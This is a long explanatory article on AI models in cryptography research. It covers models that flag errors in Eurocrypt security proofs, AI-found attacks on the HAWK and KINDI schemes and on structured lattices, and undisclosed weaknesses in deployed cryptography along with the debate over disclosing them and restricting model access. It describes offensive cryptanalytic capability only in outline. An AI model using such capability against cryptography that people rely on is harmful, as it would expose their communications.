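New cryptographic schemes usually come with a security proof, which shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve some hard mathematical problem. Earlier in 2026, Aumasson used language models to look for bugs in the security proofs in Eurocrypt 2026 papers, and they found issues in most of them. He adds that these issues made the proofs incorrect, but not necessarily the results.

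Finding a mistake in a method doesn't tell you whether its answer is wrong. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but it gives the right answer, 1/4. Cancelling the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong.

Two schemes submitted to NIST's competitions had errors in their security arguments. Luo and colleagues found a gap in HAWK's argument against forgery, but the designers could repair it, and nobody had forged a signature. KINDI's faulty proof hid a flaw that an AI model later exploited.

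Aumasson doesn't say how many proofs he tested or whether the papers' authors accepted the errors the models reported. He also doesn't say how serious the errors were, and they could range from a missing condition that an author can add in a line to a gap that nobody can close. His result therefore can't show how much of the published literature is wrong.

Many errors plausibly still get through, because reviewers don't read everything. Saarinen says that some conference papers now have full versions of 80 pages, including 50 pages of proof appendices that reviewers were not required to read. Models can read those pages cheaply. Even a model that raised many false alarms could be useful there, if authors rather than reviewers had to answer its objections before publication.

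Cong Ling, whose group's attack on HAWK failed after colleagues checked it with AI, told NIST's mailing list that the use of AI to check proofs was becoming "an increasingly serious issue". Saarinen expects some conferences to go further and require machine-checkable proofs. Reviewers would then have to read the theorem and its assumptions closely, but software could check the 50 pages of proof.

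Checking proofs by computer would make them more reliable without making them easier to understand. Saarinen recalls that the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to check one of his proofs this way. When asked in 2021 who understood it besides its authors, Scholze answered, "I guess the computer does, as does Johan Commelin". Commelin, also a mathematician, led the project. Saarinen expects that defending against AI-made attacks will require some proofs that are too complex for anyone to follow.

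### Too many correct papers

Too many correct papers can also be a problem. An applied cryptographer who replied to Green's post judges a paper by how much it matters in practice and how new its ideas are. Many good papers score well only on practical importance. They might combine two existing protocols and prove that the combination is secure, which is careful work that engineers without training in cryptography often get wrong.

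He expects models to produce such papers in a few hours, with a proof, an implementation and performance tests. Conferences would then receive so many that each paper would be worth less, even if a person had written it. He does not want to leave reviewing to models. He hopes machine-checkable proofs will become the default, but expects universities to move slowly. He also points to a debate, "IACR in the Age of AI", on the discussion site of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which runs Eurocrypt and the ePrint archive.

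He admits that "a few hours" is an exaggeration. Saarinen gives a more concrete figure from 2026, when he and doctoral students at Monash University used AI to implement three new schemes, each in two programming languages. Each scheme took one to two weeks, and he estimates that it would have taken five times as long without AI. If writing papers sped up as much and reviewing did not, conferences would have to reject far more papers or accept less careful reviews.

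Anthropic made a similar prediction in July and promised an academic workshop on the role of language models in security and cryptography research. It compared the situation to software security, where models already find bugs faster than people can sort and fix them. People would have to judge whether each result was valid, new and useful. Machine-checked proofs help with validity but do little to show whether a result is new or useful.

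Somebody has to know how the results fit together. Aumasson complains that too many papers on symmetric ciphers invent their own notation and terminology for what is fundamentally the same thing, and he wants a common framework. Ducas made much the same point in saying that mathematics needs constant maintenance.

Three attacks on HAWK appeared in one summer and ended in lattices of nearly the same shape. Nobody has published an explanation, and a paper that did so would probably be more useful than a fourth attack. Ducas told Leiden University that, with the pressure of standardisation gone, "we can take the time to understand these ideas properly". Conferences that reward only new attacks and new schemes give researchers little reason to take that time.

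### Who heard about the attacks first

Anthropic sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June and posted it to NIST's mailing list when it published on 28 July. It also shared advance copies of its research with the US government and companies it works with, and discussed the implications with them.

HAWK had no users to protect, so the delay mainly gave the designers time to check the attack and correct the attribution. A small drawback was that other cryptographers kept attacking a scheme whose designers already knew it was weak. Luo's draft, for example, is dated 17 July. But the delay also had an unplanned benefit, because Luo's attack is useful evidence of what others could find before Anthropic had published.

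In November Anthropic showed its lattice results to the government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group before publication, so the group could publish an informed assessment almost at once. Keeping the results quiet worked less well this time. Martin reports two weeks of rumours, including false claims that RSA had been broken.

| Finding | Who knew before the public | What the companies published |
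|---|---|---|
| HAWK and seven-round AES, July | HAWK's designers, selected academics, the US government and industry partners | Papers and code |
| Structured lattices, November | The Cryptography Incident Review Group and the US government | Papers and machine-checked proofs |
| Weaknesses in cryptography in use, December | The US and UK governments and at least one other company | That the weaknesses exist, but no details |

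### Attacks on cryptography in use

In July Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found an attack with an immediate effect on real systems, and said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI had found the undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography already in use. In their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

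One good reason to hold the details back is that a weakness in the mathematics can't be patched. Someone who finds a bug in a program usually gives its maker a few months to fix it before publishing, but when an algorithm is weak, everyone who uses it has to replace it, which takes years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and read them later.

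But officials reveal something about an attack when they ask the world to hurry. The NSA's joint statement with two other agencies on 2 December named no algorithm, so Valsorda turned to the NSA's technical guidance. It listed certain elliptic curves for operators to look for, including the widely used 256-bit ones, but not RSA. He reasoned that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would be a serious threat only if quantum computers had also improved, and the guidance mentioned no such progress.

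Foreign intelligence services can make the same inference, so the silence may hide less from them than from ordinary users. The inference could also be wrong, since the list may only restate current rules. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't describe the listed algorithms as weakened, and that those rules allow none of them in national security systems.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, one of HAWK's designers, gave three possible explanations: a new attack for ordinary computers, a more efficient quantum attack, or better error correction in quantum computers. He said that no public information made any of them more likely. Two days later the companies said the weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics", which seems to rule out error correction but leaves the other two possible.

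Well-informed people gave conflicting advice. Soghoian reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said Cloudflare had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. Academic cryptographers could have helped settle this, but Soghoian understands that those who know the details have had to promise secrecy. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, said very little.

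That left the NSA as the most useful public source, although many cryptographers distrust it. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the agency "quite rare".

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it discovers, but he thinks the process favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions.

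### Open models or restricted access

The US government may soon have more control over this research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that the NSA is considering requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, seeing significant code-breaking results first, and making it harder for commercial users to search for weaknesses. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources and couldn't establish whether the measures would be binding.

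The same sources say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the NSA's request. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that all three did. He reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials fear China might steal the work. He approves of the government's caution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the government should decide who sees such research.

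Saarinen had argued the opposite in August. He wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography, and says open science must resist control by companies and governments. He compares the politics of closed American models to the US government's attempts to control the spread of cryptography in the 1990s, which Geo News says failed. He reasons that AI "can't find bugs that aren't there", so more searching improves security.

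That is true in the long run, and it was immediately true for HAWK. It is less reassuring for an algorithm that millions of systems still use, because an attacker with the same open model could exploit a weakness long before all of those systems had replaced the algorithm. The case for restricting access is therefore strongest while systems are still being moved to a replacement.

Restrictions only help, though, if they last long enough. One of Reuters' sources cites estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, and says the pause has already set Anthropic back nearly two months. A 90-day lead would run out years before the US deadlines of 2030 and 2031. A rival with an equally capable model would still have to search in the right place and pay for the computing power, so the real delay could be longer. But Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly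 over math", and OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can too.

Clearances would also exclude many of the people best able to check the results. HAWK's designers, who confirmed Anthropic's attack, include researchers in the Netherlands, France and Britain. One source told Reuters that some cryptographers from outside the United States might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

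Cost already limits who can do this research; Green said he had neither Mythos nor $100,000 to spend. Saarinen could test the Guessing Game because ordinary customers could use Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for cryptanalysis. OpenAI and Anthropic say their new limits concern widely used cryptography, which would leave researchers free to attack candidates like HAWK. That line is hard to draw in practice. Safeguards on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 had already kept both models out of CryptanalysisBench, although most of its tasks involve schemes that lost NIST competitions.
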